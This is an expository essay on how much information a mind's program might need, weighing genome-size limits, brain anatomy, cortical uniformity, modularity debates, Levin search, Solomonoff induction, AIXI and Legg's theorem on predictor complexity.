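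Their training method also differs from evolution. The small network copies weights that the large one has just learned, as if parents could write their experience into their children's genes. The researchers chose the overall layout of each large network, and the compression figures don't include that choice.

Barabási and colleagues had compressed the digit task even further with a model closer to biology. Each neuron expresses some genes, and a table of gene interactions determines how strongly two neurons connect. In the version that worked best, neurons sit on a grid and each gene is most active around one point, so a neuron's position determines which genes it expresses. The number of parameters depends on how many genes and layers there are, not on how many neurons there are. About 160 parameters generated all of a network's roughly 620,000 weights, a 4,000-fold compression, and the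 network got over 80% of digits right.

In the same work, Barabási and colleagues also built networks from random patterns, training only a small set of numbers that determined how to mix them. For the network just described, this method did about as well as the biological one, which makes the biological result less impressive. Recognising digits apparently takes very few well-chosen numbers, so high compression on this task may be better evidence about the task than about brains.

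In the most recent of these experiments, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to remember the last few digits in a stream of 0s and 1s. In one task, the network had to report whether the last *n* digits contained an odd or even number of 1s, for every *n* up to some limit. Whenever the network mastered one length, the researchers added an exact copy of its basic module to handle the next. Only the final readout and the connections between modules continued to change. The team trained these connections directly in some networks and used a small network to generate them in others, as Shuvaev and colleagues had done.

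With direct training, the number of parameters grew in proportion to the number of modules and to the square of their size, so with 80 neurons per module, each new module added 6,400 connections to learn. The generating network stayed almost the same size however many modules it linked. The connections it produced were also more similar across modules, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for direct training. When modules had fewer than 60 neurons, the generated networks were more robust to random changes to their weights.

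A rule that a brain can reuse for each new module is roughly what Zador's argument requires, and here such a rule handled longer and longer sequences with almost no extra resources. But the researchers designed the row of copied modules, the generator produced only the links between them, and some generators took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting weights. The odd-or-even task also suits a repeated module because it repeats one operation at every length. The generator had similar advantages on a second task, comparing the latest digit with earlier ones. Hamidi and colleagues suggest this task needs more varied connections, although it is the easier of the two. Nobody knows how much of human thought is regular enough for such a generator.

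### Kurzweil, Myers and what the genome leaves out

In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that people could understand the brain within a couple of decades. He estimated that the genome could be compressed to about 50 megabytes, and that about half of this, which he equated with a million lines of code, described the brain. PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, objected on his blog that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and for switching genes on and off, not a design for a brain. A brain results only when cells interact with each other and their surroundings over months of growth, so to get from the sequence to the brain, someone would have to work out how all those proteins fold and interact. Kurzweil replied that he had proposed to study brains, not to start from the sequence, and had cited the genome only to show that the brain's design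 has limited complexity.

Myers was right that having the code isn't the same as understanding it. Kurzweil converted a length into an amount of work with his million lines, as Turing did with his billion digits. But Myers's objection doesn't refute the limit on complexity. Refuting it would require a source of information besides the genome, and the candidates are development, the environment and physics.

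A small genome develops into an enormous body, much as a video game can use procedural generation to build a whole landscape from a short number called a seed. But getting a particular useful design still requires finding a genome that produces it. There are only 2^n possible genomes of *n* bits, so they can lead to at most 2^n different outcomes in a given environment, leaving aside chance. If a useful feature appears in only one out of 2^100 random genomes, finding it by trying genomes at random will take about 2^100 attempts, or roughly 10^30, however intricate the growth process is. Protein folding, for example, is extremely hard to simulate, yet random DNA still gives useless proteins. The complexity of folding only makes it harder to tell which sequence does what.

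An animal short of food burns less energy to keep warm, a response that depends on an inborn connection between cell groups in two parts of the brain. Nothing in chemistry favours this connection over a harmful one, such as one that gives a hungry animal goose bumps, so some part of the genome has to account for it. The genome's size therefore limits how many such connections a brain can have.

Under this argument, a growth process that already favours useful results can still help. Chemistry makes some structures easy to form, such as the membranes that form by themselves when certain fats meet water. The cell's machinery helps much more, but the genome already contains much of the information needed to build that machinery.

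Learning within a lifetime is an exception, because a learning algorithm changes in response to feedback on what it tries, and can end up with far more useful structure than its code contained. Guessing 100 binary digits takes on the order of 2^100 attempts if the only feedback is whether all of them are right, but at most 100 guesses if the feedback comes after each digit. Zador gives a one-sentence wiring rule that uses feedback: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. Following this rule produces a very strong player.

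When the new structure comes from data, such as the language a child hears, the algorithmic complexity of the brain state can rise far above the genome's. A program that learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, needs no outside data, so its complexity stays low. In an animal, the instructions for the learning algorithm still have to fit in the genome.

**The womb and the environment.** Kerstjens and colleagues write that the basic wiring of a vertebrate brain forms before birth, "in near informational isolation from the external world". The womb supplies the food, warmth and hormones that growth depends on, but it is unlikely to contain the plan for a visual system. The genome also encodes the womb itself. The fostered deer mice show that even a behaviour as elaborate as burrowing can persist when a different mother raises the pups.

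Experience contributes to normal development. The visual system, for instance, needs light to mature properly. The right kind of light is so reliable that the genome can leave part of the job to it, so the innate design may be shorter than it would have to be in the dark. A limit on the program for an adult human mind based on the genome's size would therefore have to include the information in that person's surroundings. This is a smaller problem for someone building a learning machine, because cameras and recordings can supply sights and sounds. The builder needs to know how long the program must be, given roughly the input that a child receives.

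A few people have suggested that the constants of nature contain the part of the brain's design that is missing from the genome. A constant may have infinitely many digits, and in a chaotic system, changing even a very distant digit eventually changes what happens. Observers can exist only in a universe that permits brains, so the constants we measure may favour brains.

This confuses what affects a brain's exact state with what specifies its design. Changing the billionth digit of a physical constant would soon put molecules in different places, but heat constantly moves them around and neurons still work. The brain would end up in a different state through different accidents, with the same innate design. If only the first hundred digits of each constant matter, 25 constants add about one kilobyte. Physics also can't explain the differences between the brains of mice, octopuses and people,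 which developed under the same constants from different genomes. Our physical laws could still make brains in general easier to grow than other laws would, but nobody knows how to measure that contribution.

### Estimates of the human difference

Smith's 2006 estimate is far lower than tens of megabytes. He put the blueprint that makes humans intelligent, unlike other animals, at either 6 or 81 kilobytes, give or take a factor of four. He looked for the narrowest point in the flow of information from DNA to a thinking person. He placed it in the network of chemical reactions inside a cell, which he called the proteome, because he thought everything about growth passes through it.

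Smith counted 23,000 proteins and 10,000 other important chemicals. He assumed that, on average, two other chemicals directly affect each one, and that a few bits are enough to record the strength of each effect. The connections, strengths and starting concentrations came to 2.4 million bits in total. If the many pieces that cells cut and splice while reading genes also matter, the network has about 415,000 members and the total is 32 million bits. He then kept only 2% of each total, because human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98% alike.

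Smith's formula for the connections uses base-2 logarithms because it counts bits, but his printed figures match natural logarithms. Correcting this small mistake raises the results to about 7 and 93 kilobytes, well within his margin. His assumptions are a much bigger problem. Two influences per chemical is a guess, and doubling it would raise the total by roughly half. The 2% is a worse assumption because it measures the difference in letters rather than in the network. One changed letter can alter a protein that affects many others, and Smith quotes a finding that only 29% of genes code for identical proteins in humans and chimpanzees.

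Smith offered two checks, neither very reassuring. One adapts a calculation by the AI researcher Eric Baum. In an experiment, about one in 10^11 random short proteins could bind to a particular molecule, so Baum supposed that 37 bits are enough to specify what any protein does. Allowing twice that for each of about 23,000 genes gives 1.7 million bits for a human being, close to Smith's lower total. Smith admits that this is "a rather dramatic extrapolation from one data point".

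The other check starts from the 40 million differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes. Smith kept 2% of them, because 98% of human DNA was then commonly thought to be junk, and allowed 10 bits for each. Half of the changes happened in the chimpanzee lineage, which leaves 4 million bits, or 500 kilobytes, for the human lineage. If a tenth of the genome matters, the same method gives 2.5 megabytes, about thirty times the larger of his two estimates. This figure is probably too high, because selection slows change in the parts that matter.

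Even if Smith's figure were correct, it would measure only the conditional complexity of a human, which is the information needed to specify a human once a chimpanzee is already specified. This can be much less than the information needed to specify a human from scratch, just as a software update can be much shorter than the program it modifies and doesn't work without that program. Chimpanzees can already see, remember, plan and learn, but an AI developer has no ape brain to modify. We can therefore infer little from the figure about how long a program for a mind must be when the developer starts from something else.

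Population genetics offers a way to put an upper limit on the same difference without counting molecules. Selection adds information to a genome by removing some variants and keeping others. If half of each generation dies before breeding, and genes alone determine which half, selection adds about one bit, the information needed to answer one yes-or-no question. Robert Worden argued in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) that a species can gain at most a few bits per generation, and that any one part of the body, such as the brain, typically gains only a small fraction of a bit. He concluded that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee's by at most 5 kilobytes of genetic design. That limit works out to about a seventh of a bit per generation over the roughly 300,000 generations since the two lines separated.

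Worden's number is close to Smith's lower estimate, but this is weak confirmation, because each depends heavily on its own assumptions. Worden had to decide what share of selection acted on the brain. His limit also applies only to information gained, so if chimpanzees have lost some ability since the common ancestor, the limit would not cover that part of the present difference between them and humans. Selection also acts on enormous numbers of egg and sperm cells, but it mostly affects how well the cells work and hardly affects brains at all.

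Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit. They measured information as how far selection moves the mix of genes in a population from what chance alone would produce. This information can build up no faster than the cost of selection multiplied by the population size. For a population of ten thousand, this limit is far looser than one that depends on the cost alone. They also found that a bit spread across many genes, each under weak selection, takes much less selection to maintain than a bit that depends on a single gene. Many human mental traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, so 5 kilobytes may be too low, though the general limit doesn't give a better figure for the brain.

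## Whether brains are simpler than organisms, and minds simpler than brains

The tens of megabytes of innate design in a human genome cover the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Benson-Tilsen's third premise is that a brain is less algorithmically complex than its organism, and his fourth is that the aspects of the brain that matter for having a mind are considerably simpler still. The third premise almost follows from the definition of K, but the definition doesn't determine how much simpler the brain is.

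### Parts and wholes

Suppose a program prints a description of a whole body, cell by cell. With a few more instructions, to keep the cells of the brain and discard the others, it prints only the brain. The same trick works for any part of anything:

K(part) ≤ K(whole) + K(location of the part | whole) + a constant

The location term can be large. A few lines of code can print a list of all million-bit strings in numerical order, so the list has very low K. The coin string is on the list, but specifying its position takes about a million bits. A simple whole can therefore have extremely complex parts. A brain is much easier to locate, because it is one connected organ in the same place in every body. So it can't be much more complex than the organism, provided that both are described in the same detail.

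It may not be much simpler either. Apart from small terms that grow only with the logarithm of the quantities involved, the two are related by

K(organism) ≈ K(brain) + K(rest of the organism | brain)

The gap is the information needed to specify the rest of the body once the brain is specified. If the description of the brain goes down to individual molecules, the gap is very small, because almost every brain cell contains the complete genome. A program could read the genome from one neuron and get most of the innate design for the liver and the skin.

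A brain can be substantially simpler than its organism only in a coarser description, such as one that lists kinds of cells and their connections but leaves out their DNA. Even then, the shortest program for a brain might grow a whole body and discard everything but the brain. An embryo uses many of the same genes to build its brain, limbs and gut, so leaving out the limbs and gut might not shorten the program by much.

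Comparing the state of an adult brain with the innate design of an organism reverses the order. Michael Nielsen's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks, allows ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections, which gives about 70 quadrillion bits, or nearly 9 petabytes. That is only an upper limit on K, but even the earlier guess of 12.5 gigabytes of accidental detail in an adult brain is about 160 times the 78 megabytes of useful DNA. Comparing the state of an adult brain with that of an adult body restores the usual order, because the body includes the brain. Benson-Tilsen's third premise is most useful as a comparison of two innate designs.

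### How much of the genome a brain uses

Gene activity gives a rough idea of the gap between the two designs. A gene counts as detected in the brain if brain tissue contains more than a threshold amount of the RNA that cells copy from it. The Human Protein Atlas, which maps where in the body each gene is active, has published counts of detected genes in *Protein profiles of different regions of the brain* (version 21) and *The brain section* (version 23).

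| Protein-coding genes | Version 21 | Version 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in the brain | 16,465 | 15,331 |
| More active in the brain than elsewhere ("elevated") | 2,685 | 2,197 |
| Detected only in the brain | 202 | 97 |

Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Version 21 uses a total of 20,090, while *The 2025 Report on the Human Proteome* (2026) uses a reference list of 19,435 proteins. The brain uses roughly four fifths of the genes, and at most about 1% are active only in the brain. The count of brain-only genes is not very reliable, because it halved between the two versions, which used different data to represent the brain in comparisons with other organs.

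If the 78 megabytes were spread evenly over the genes, the genes detected in the brain would account for about 60 megabytes. The genes elevated in the brain would account for 8 to 10 megabytes, and those detected only in the brain for less than one. Kurzweil's guess that half of the design information describes the brain falls within this range.

The lower figures are too low for a program that grows a brain out of living cells, since neurons also need the genes that let any cell make proteins and burn sugar. They might be high enough for a program that describes only neurons and their connections rather than living cells. But the assumption of an even spread is doubtful. Much of the DNA that selection maintains controls when genes are active, and a gene that is active throughout the body can have a separate control region for the brain. The brain could therefore account for a lot of design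 information without many genes of its own.

Cell types also suggest that the brain takes a lot of information to specify. Researchers can sort cells by which genes are active in them, and *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain* (2023) does this for about four million cells. It divides them into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters, so the number of "types" depends heavily on how finely one divides them. For the 2023 human brain atlas, researchers sampled over 100 places in three adult brains. According to the conference report *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022*, they analysed more than 3.3 million cells and grouped them into 31 broad superclusters. The finest divisions number in the thousands, and many of these types are outside the cortex.

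*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review article that has not been peer reviewed, compares the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of neuron types. The cortex and the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, have the most neurons, but mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations. The variety is greatest in deeper regions such as the hypothalamus, which regulates things like hunger and body temperature, and the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing.

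If each new cell type takes extra instructions, then much of the brain's innate design specifies regions that regulate the body. But the number of cell types isn't a direct measure of how many bits the design takes. Cells of the same type can carry different positional signals, such as the inherited patterns of gene expression that Kerstjens and colleagues think guide axons, so two patches of cortex made of the same cell types could differ in their inherited wiring.

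### What a mind could do without

A mind running on a computer doesn't need to burn sugar, fight infections, grow from an embryo or repair tissue, so its program can leave out everything a brain cell does for those purposes. It can also leave out most bodily regulation. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit to activate dozens of muscles in the head in the right order, and to coordinate them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. Chen and Macosko describe swallowing as one of hundreds of stereotyped behaviours that the genome has to encode. Each needs its own inputs, outputs and timing, which would explain why regions like the brainstem have so many kinds of cell.

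Some large structures may be unnecessary as well. Steven Byrnes notes in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised in 2026) that people can live independently and hold down a job without a cerebellum, which normally contains more than half of the brain's neurons. Leaving out the cerebellum removes many neurons but might not shorten the program much, because the cerebellum is so repetitive.

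Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain's volume and consists mainly of the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a region below the cortex. In his view it starts out useless to the animal, like a neural network with random weights, and becomes useful only as it learns. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It contains reflexes and drives, and sends the learning subsystem signals such as rewards.

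Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised in 2026) compares the steering subsystem to what programmers call business logic, code that implements a long list of specific requirements. In tax software, one requirement might be that companies in certain states attach a certain form. The corresponding rules in a genome would cover vomiting, goosebumps and the fear of heights. Such a list can't be derived from a general principle, so it can't be compressed very much.

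Byrnes thinks general intelligence needs at least an innate drive towards curiosity early in training, and probably something that directs attention to people, language or technology. Without such direction, a curious learner might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in a cellular automaton it runs in its head. But he thinks a mind could do without the drives behind hunger, disgust and sympathy. For sympathy, he cites high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but can still understand the world well.

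This supports the fourth premise because it identifies many things to remove. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes concludes that understanding the brain well enough to build an AI like it is dramatically easier than understanding the brain. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train a standard kind of image-recognition network.

The part-whole inequality is less useful here than it was for brains and bodies. The aspects of a brain that matter for thinking don't form one connected piece, and nobody knows exactly which they are. Describing how to separate them from everything else could take many bits. A designer can avoid this problem by writing a different program that thinks equally well, but then the brain's complexity no longer provides an upper limit on the program's length.

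### Evidence about the cortex

How much simpler a mind is than a brain depends largely on what remains in the learning subsystem. Learning from scratch doesn't guarantee simplicity, since, as Byrnes points out, 50,000 parts of the cortex could each do it with a completely different learning algorithm. He doesn't believe they do, because he accepts a version of cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed this in the 1970s. If he was right, vision, language and planning differ mainly in what the cortex receives as input, and discovering the shared algorithm could explain a great deal about all three.

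The most striking evidence comes from an experiment that Nielsen describes. In 2000, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues reported rerouting signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The auditory cortex then developed groups of neurons that each responded to lines at a particular orientation, arranged in a map like the one in a normal visual cortex. Simple behavioural tests suggested that the ferrets could use the rewired cortex to see in a rudimentary way.

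But the map was less orderly than a normal one, and the tests covered only very basic vision. The experiment therefore shows that the auditory cortex can organise itself around visual input, but not that it does so as well as the visual cortex. Two areas could share much of their learning machinery and still have inherited features that suit each to its usual job.

Anatomy gives mixed evidence on whether the cortex runs a single algorithm. Most areas of the human cortex have six layers of cells, but some older areas have three, and parts of the primate visual cortex have more than six. Areas also differ in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their neurons and their connections to the rest of the brain. Byrnes cites a study that distinguishes 180 areas. He replies that three-layered cortex grades fairly smoothly into six-layered cortex, as one would expect from varying the settings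 of a single algorithm. Two unrelated algorithms usually have no working intermediate versions. For example, no series of small changes turns a program that sorts a list into one that solves logic puzzles while keeping it useful at every step. But nobody has shown that the computations change smoothly along with the anatomy.

Differences between cortical areas may also take very little information to specify. With 180 areas, a table that gives every possible connection between them a one-byte strength would take about 32 kilobytes. A hundred one-byte settings for each area, such as how fast it learns, would add 18 kilobytes. Even a separate 10-kilobyte learning algorithm for each area would take only 1.8 megabytes in total. These sizes are guesses, but they show that the cortex could be far from uniform and still much simpler than the whole brain's innate design.

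Some of the variation may be unnecessary for intelligence. Infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, so other tissue can apparently take over. Byrnes suggests that some specialised architecture only speeds up learning or serves abilities that an AI wouldn't need, such as a sense of smell. An engineer could also copy useful settings from published neuroscience.

A separate dispute is whether the cortex has any useful content at birth. Byrnes argues that it does not. He says the brainstem has its own circuits for vision and movement, and can produce the innate behaviours Zador cites, such as a colt walking within hours of birth, without the cortex. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds, wired directly to another that makes them run away. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and the brainstem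 may differ in how much they learn.

Newborns could in principle settle the matter, but they are difficult to study. Some developmental researchers argue that the cortex doesn't control movement at birth and takes over gradually over the first year and beyond. Others have long taught that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, which would require a fairly sophisticated innate ability. Yet babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

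Byrnes makes a more theoretical argument, based on wiring. In several brain regions, huge numbers of tiny neurons appear to mix their inputs in random combinations. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a similar structure. If the connections really are random, any later stage has to learn which combinations are useful, because the genome can't specify in advance what each neuron will respond to. This is good evidence that those circuits learn from scratch, but weaker evidence about the rest of the cortex. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is hard for anyone else to check.

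### One principle or many

People who doubt that there is a simple core often argue from evolution. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that studying an organism is like reverse engineering a machine with many different components. Natural selection keeps whatever works and has no particular tendency to produce simple or general designs. On their view, the mind contains many specialised modules, each adapted to a recurring problem such as choosing a mate or detecting cheats. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued that the cortex may use a variety of elementary operations rather than repeating a single one everywhere.

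Two kinds of evidence seem to support them: people in all known cultures have music, dance, verbs and swear words, and many mental functions occupy roughly the same place in everybody's brain. Nielsen quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who concluded about intelligence that "the trick is that there is no trick". In Minsky's theory, intelligence comes from many simple but very different processes working together.

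Neither kind of evidence rules out a common algorithm. If the nerves from the eyes always arrive at the same part of the cortex, vision will end up there in everybody, even if that part could have learned something else. Universal behaviour could come from innate drives in the brainstem together with similar experiences. Nielsen adds that physicists once faced a comparable variety in the motions of planets, comets and tides, until Newton explained them all with one law of gravitation. But his analogy shows only that variety can have a simple explanation, and medicine has found no single law behind the heart, the kidneys and the liver.

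Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, compares the parts of a mind to organs. He describes intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", produced by many subsystems that depend on each other. Removing a person's heart is fatal, and he expects that leaving out an essential mental subsystem would be just as serious. He accuses AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one principle such as logic or parallel processing will explain everything. He thinks this has led them to leave out parts of the mind that they wrongly considered irrelevant.

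Face recognition, one of Yudkowsky's examples, also supports the other side. It looks like a narrow human speciality, and researchers have linked it to a particular part of the cortex, but he cites evidence that people with damage to the face-recognition system also lose other kinds of fine visual expertise. So a module that seems to serve one purpose may be part of a general ability to learn.

Yudkowsky's account is compatible with the fourth premise. A hundred subsystems of 20 kilobytes each would total two megabytes, still far less than a body needs. Thousands of them could approach the size of the brain's whole innate design. The number of subsystems may matter more for research than for K, since someone has to discover each one or find a process that does.

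Pauli Salo, a cognitive scientist, rejects the simple core more directly. In *Conceptual and Computational Intractability*, he argues that human psychology is irreducibly complex in Kolmogorov's sense. A short chess program can find good moves by searching through millions of positions. People seem to consider only about 50, so Salo concludes that they must rely on a great deal of stored information. He thinks the same is true of common sense, and that computer models have been unreliable or slow because their programs were too short.

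Salo's trade-off between the length of a program and its running time is real, but the long, fast program doesn't have to be innate. AlphaZero, for example, acquired its stored information in training. His argument therefore applies more to the state of an expert's brain than to its innate design. Byrnes disputes Salo's dismissal of general learning algorithms as a mistaken empiricist assumption.

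*An Advent of Thought* (Kaarel, 2025) raises a different problem, which concerns the common picture of a thinking system as a fixed structure that experience fills with content. For example, the designer might supply the machinery for building a model of the world, and the system would fill the model with objects and facts. Kaarel claims that if such a system can really be understood from its fixed structure, it will do no impressive mathematics or science unless it has more computing power than would fit in the galaxy. If it does succeed, its designers don't understand how it works beyond the level at which they built it, much as someone could know all the physical laws of a universe without understanding the life in it.

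Kaarel presents this as a strong claim, not a proof, and typically gives his individual claims a probability of at least 85%. He accepts that an impressive thinker could arise from a simple, well-understood base, so his objection is compatible with a low K for the program that starts the process. But it does make "the relevant aspects" of a brain ambiguous. If a mathematician's ways of thinking are largely learned and keep changing, the innate learning algorithm is only a small part of what makes that person good at mathematics. The fourth premise could then be true of the algorithm without being true of the mathematician.

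Byrnes would probably agree that the learned part is hard to understand, since he expects it to consist of huge unlabelled data structures. But he thinks the algorithm that builds them has to be fairly simple and rely on broad regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. People invented quantum mechanics, which has nothing to do with the conditions their ancestors lived in, and he can't see how a system of many special-purpose parts could have done that. This is a good reason to expect something general in the brain, but a weaker reason to expect a single mechanism, because several mechanisms could be general in combination, and physicists also had centuries of mathematics to build on.

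Nielsen leans towards simplicity too, but mainly because he thinks optimism makes researchers more productive. He doesn't expect anyone to find a program that implements human-level intelligence in under a thousand lines. He ends with the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark that some developments in AI might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen can therefore favour simple, powerful ideas and still expect AI to require many of them.

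### From ape to human

Chimpanzees have brains much like ours and diverged from our lineage only a few million years ago, so the difference between the two species might reveal what human intelligence requires. How much human and chimpanzee DNA differs depends on the method of counting. Nielsen uses 125 million base pairs, about 4% of the genome, while Smith uses 40 million differences. The two figures are compatible because a single insertion of a thousand base pairs counts as one difference but adds a thousand to the base-pair total.

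The complete ape genomes published in 2025 make the choice of method matter even more. Where human and chimpanzee sequences line up one to one, about 1.5% of the letters differ. But more than a tenth of the sequence doesn't line up this way, largely because each lineage has repeated, lost or rearranged stretches of DNA. Many of these changes take few bits to describe, since an instruction to copy a long stretch can be short.

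Nielsen allows two bits for each of the 125 million base pairs that differ between humans and chimpanzees, and assumes that half of these bits concern the brain. This gives 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes, which he compares to thirty copies of the King James Bible. If only a tenth of that affects how the organism works, about 1.6 megabytes remain. He guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought are in this difference rather than in what people share with chimpanzees, though he admits he has no compelling argument for this.

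Evidence about brain size suggests the opposite. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted neurons by dissolving brains into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. They found about 86 billion neurons in a human brain, roughly the number they would expect in any primate brain of that size, so the human brain seems to be an ordinary large primate brain in this respect. As primate brains get larger, the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion. In rodents, the neurons get larger too, so a bigger brain has fewer of them per gram.

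The brain's proportions also changed. Byrnes reports that the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the human brain and 79% of the chimpanzee brain, compared with 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. Chen and Macosko attribute the growth of the human cortex to extra divisions of the cells that produce neurons. One more round of division can in principle double the number of neurons, and the genome can specify it with a small change to an existing instruction. A change that small fits the few kilobytes Worden allowed for the human difference, and would help explain how human intelligence could evolve in a short time.

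Neuron counts don't show how the neurons are connected or how they learn, so humans may also have some new mechanisms, perhaps for language. But if the change was mostly in scale, chimpanzees already had most of the mechanisms, and comparing them with humans can't show how complicated those mechanisms are. Mathias Uhlén, who directs the Human Protein Atlas, said in Technology Networks' *Atlas reveals all proteins in the human brain* that mammals share a blueprint for the brain. Much of the design is therefore probably far older than apes.

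Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect the important machinery to be old and universal. If an eye needed five genes, and each were independently present in a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Selection can therefore build a complex organ only if nearly everyone already has the earlier parts. He concludes that AI researchers should study what separates a human from an amoeba rather than the small differences between people.

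## Why a short program can be hard to find

A program may be called simple because it is short, because it is easy to find, or because it needs little computation to run. A random 100-bit password is short and takes seconds to type, but a thief who doesn't know it has about 10^30 possibilities to try. A program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game is also short, and a student could write it, but no computer could finish calculating its first move. Algorithmic complexity measures only a program's length, but engineers also need to be able to find the program and run it.

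### Searching without clues

Finding a particular n-bit program by blind trial takes on the order of 2^n attempts, and the same is true of an n-bit genome. A machine that had tested 10^18 programs a second since the Big Bang would have covered every program of up to about 117 bits, which is less than fifteen characters of text. A one-page program of three kilobytes has 24,000 bits, so there are about 10^7,225 candidates of that length.

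Programmers write one-page programs every day without searching this way. They know a lot about which programs are likely to work, and they can usually test a program in parts, which helps in the same way as feedback after each guessed digit. If a tester can check the 24,000 bits in 1,000 separate parts of 24 bits, finding them all takes at most about 17 billion trials, which a computer can manage.

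Many different programs may also do what the searcher wants. If one program in a million works, a random search will take about a million trials on average, however long the programs are. An AI developer doesn't need to find one particular mind, but nobody knows what fraction of programs would produce any mind at all.

Some candidate programs run forever, and a searcher can't always tell which. In the 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a method that avoids this problem, now called Levin search. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program of n bits about 1/2^n of the computing time, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. If a program of n bits produces a correct answer in t steps, the search finds it after roughly 2^n × t steps, provided checking an answer is quick.

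In one sense, no method is much faster than Levin search. A cleverer method is itself a program, so Levin search eventually runs it too, and takes longer than the method alone by a factor of about 2^k, where k is the method's length in bits. Theorists treat this factor as a constant because it doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but for a one-page method it is about 10^7,225.

Levin also defined a measure of complexity that counts running time as well as length:

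Kt(x) = the lowest value of |p| + log₂ t, among programs p that print x in t steps

Levin search finds x in about 2^Kt(x) steps. One extra bit of program length lengthens the search as much as a doubling of the program's running time, so a long running time adds little to Kt. A trillion steps add 40 bits, and 10^120 steps, far more than any computer could perform, add about 400. A program that simulates a small universe and picks out an inhabitant could therefore have a lower Kt than a one-page program that runs on a laptop, even though an engineer would choose the laptop program.

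### Ideal predictors that no computer can run

Two famous definitions make intelligence look extremely simple. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting the next item in any sequence, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones:

M(x) = the sum of 1/2^|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x

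The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). After fifty repetitions of 01, for example, a program that prints 01 forever has a lot of weight. A program that prints 01 fifty times and then switches to something else may need 20 more bits, which would give it about a millionth of that weight.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that computable sources of data include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his prediction method has a limited total error on any such source. Over an infinite run of predictions, the expected sum of the squared errors in its probabilities is at most about 0.35 times the source's complexity in bits. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, that sum is at most about 350.

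But no program can calculate M, for the same reason that none can calculate K. A computer can only approach M from below, and there is no general way to tell how close it is. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), any predictor with Solomonoff's guarantee must be incomputable, and every computable method makes infinitely many errors on some sequences. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that different computable approximations don't always converge with each other, so the choice of approximation can matter.

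Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, can be defined in one line of mathematics. It receives observations and numerical rewards. Before each action, it considers every program that could be generating them, gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff did, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI's one-line definition puts no upper limit on the algorithmic complexity of a mind, because that complexity, K, is the length of a program, and no program can compute AIXI's choices. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps. It needs about t × 2^l steps for every action. If l is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, that is about t × 10^301 steps.

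### Legg's theorem

Perhaps some other predictor could be short, computable and nearly as general. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, showed in 2006 that there is a limit to this. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are right. The theorem states that a predictor p that can learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n must itself satisfy

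K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n.

The proof uses a sequence that p always predicts wrongly. A program generates it by simulating p, computing p's guess for the next bit, outputting the opposite, and repeating this forever. This program consists of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, so p's complexity can't be much less than n.

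The theorem implies that no very short program can learn every pattern. For example, a one-kilobyte learner can't learn every pattern that a ten-kilobyte program can generate, even with unlimited data, time and memory.

The theorem still allows a short program to learn complex things. A sequence that repeats the same million coin tosses forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor of a few lines can learn it by looking for repetition and copying what came before. The million bits come from the data. A short learner with a lot of data can therefore learn far more detail than its own program contains, as long as the patterns are of kinds it can recognise, but it will fail on some others.

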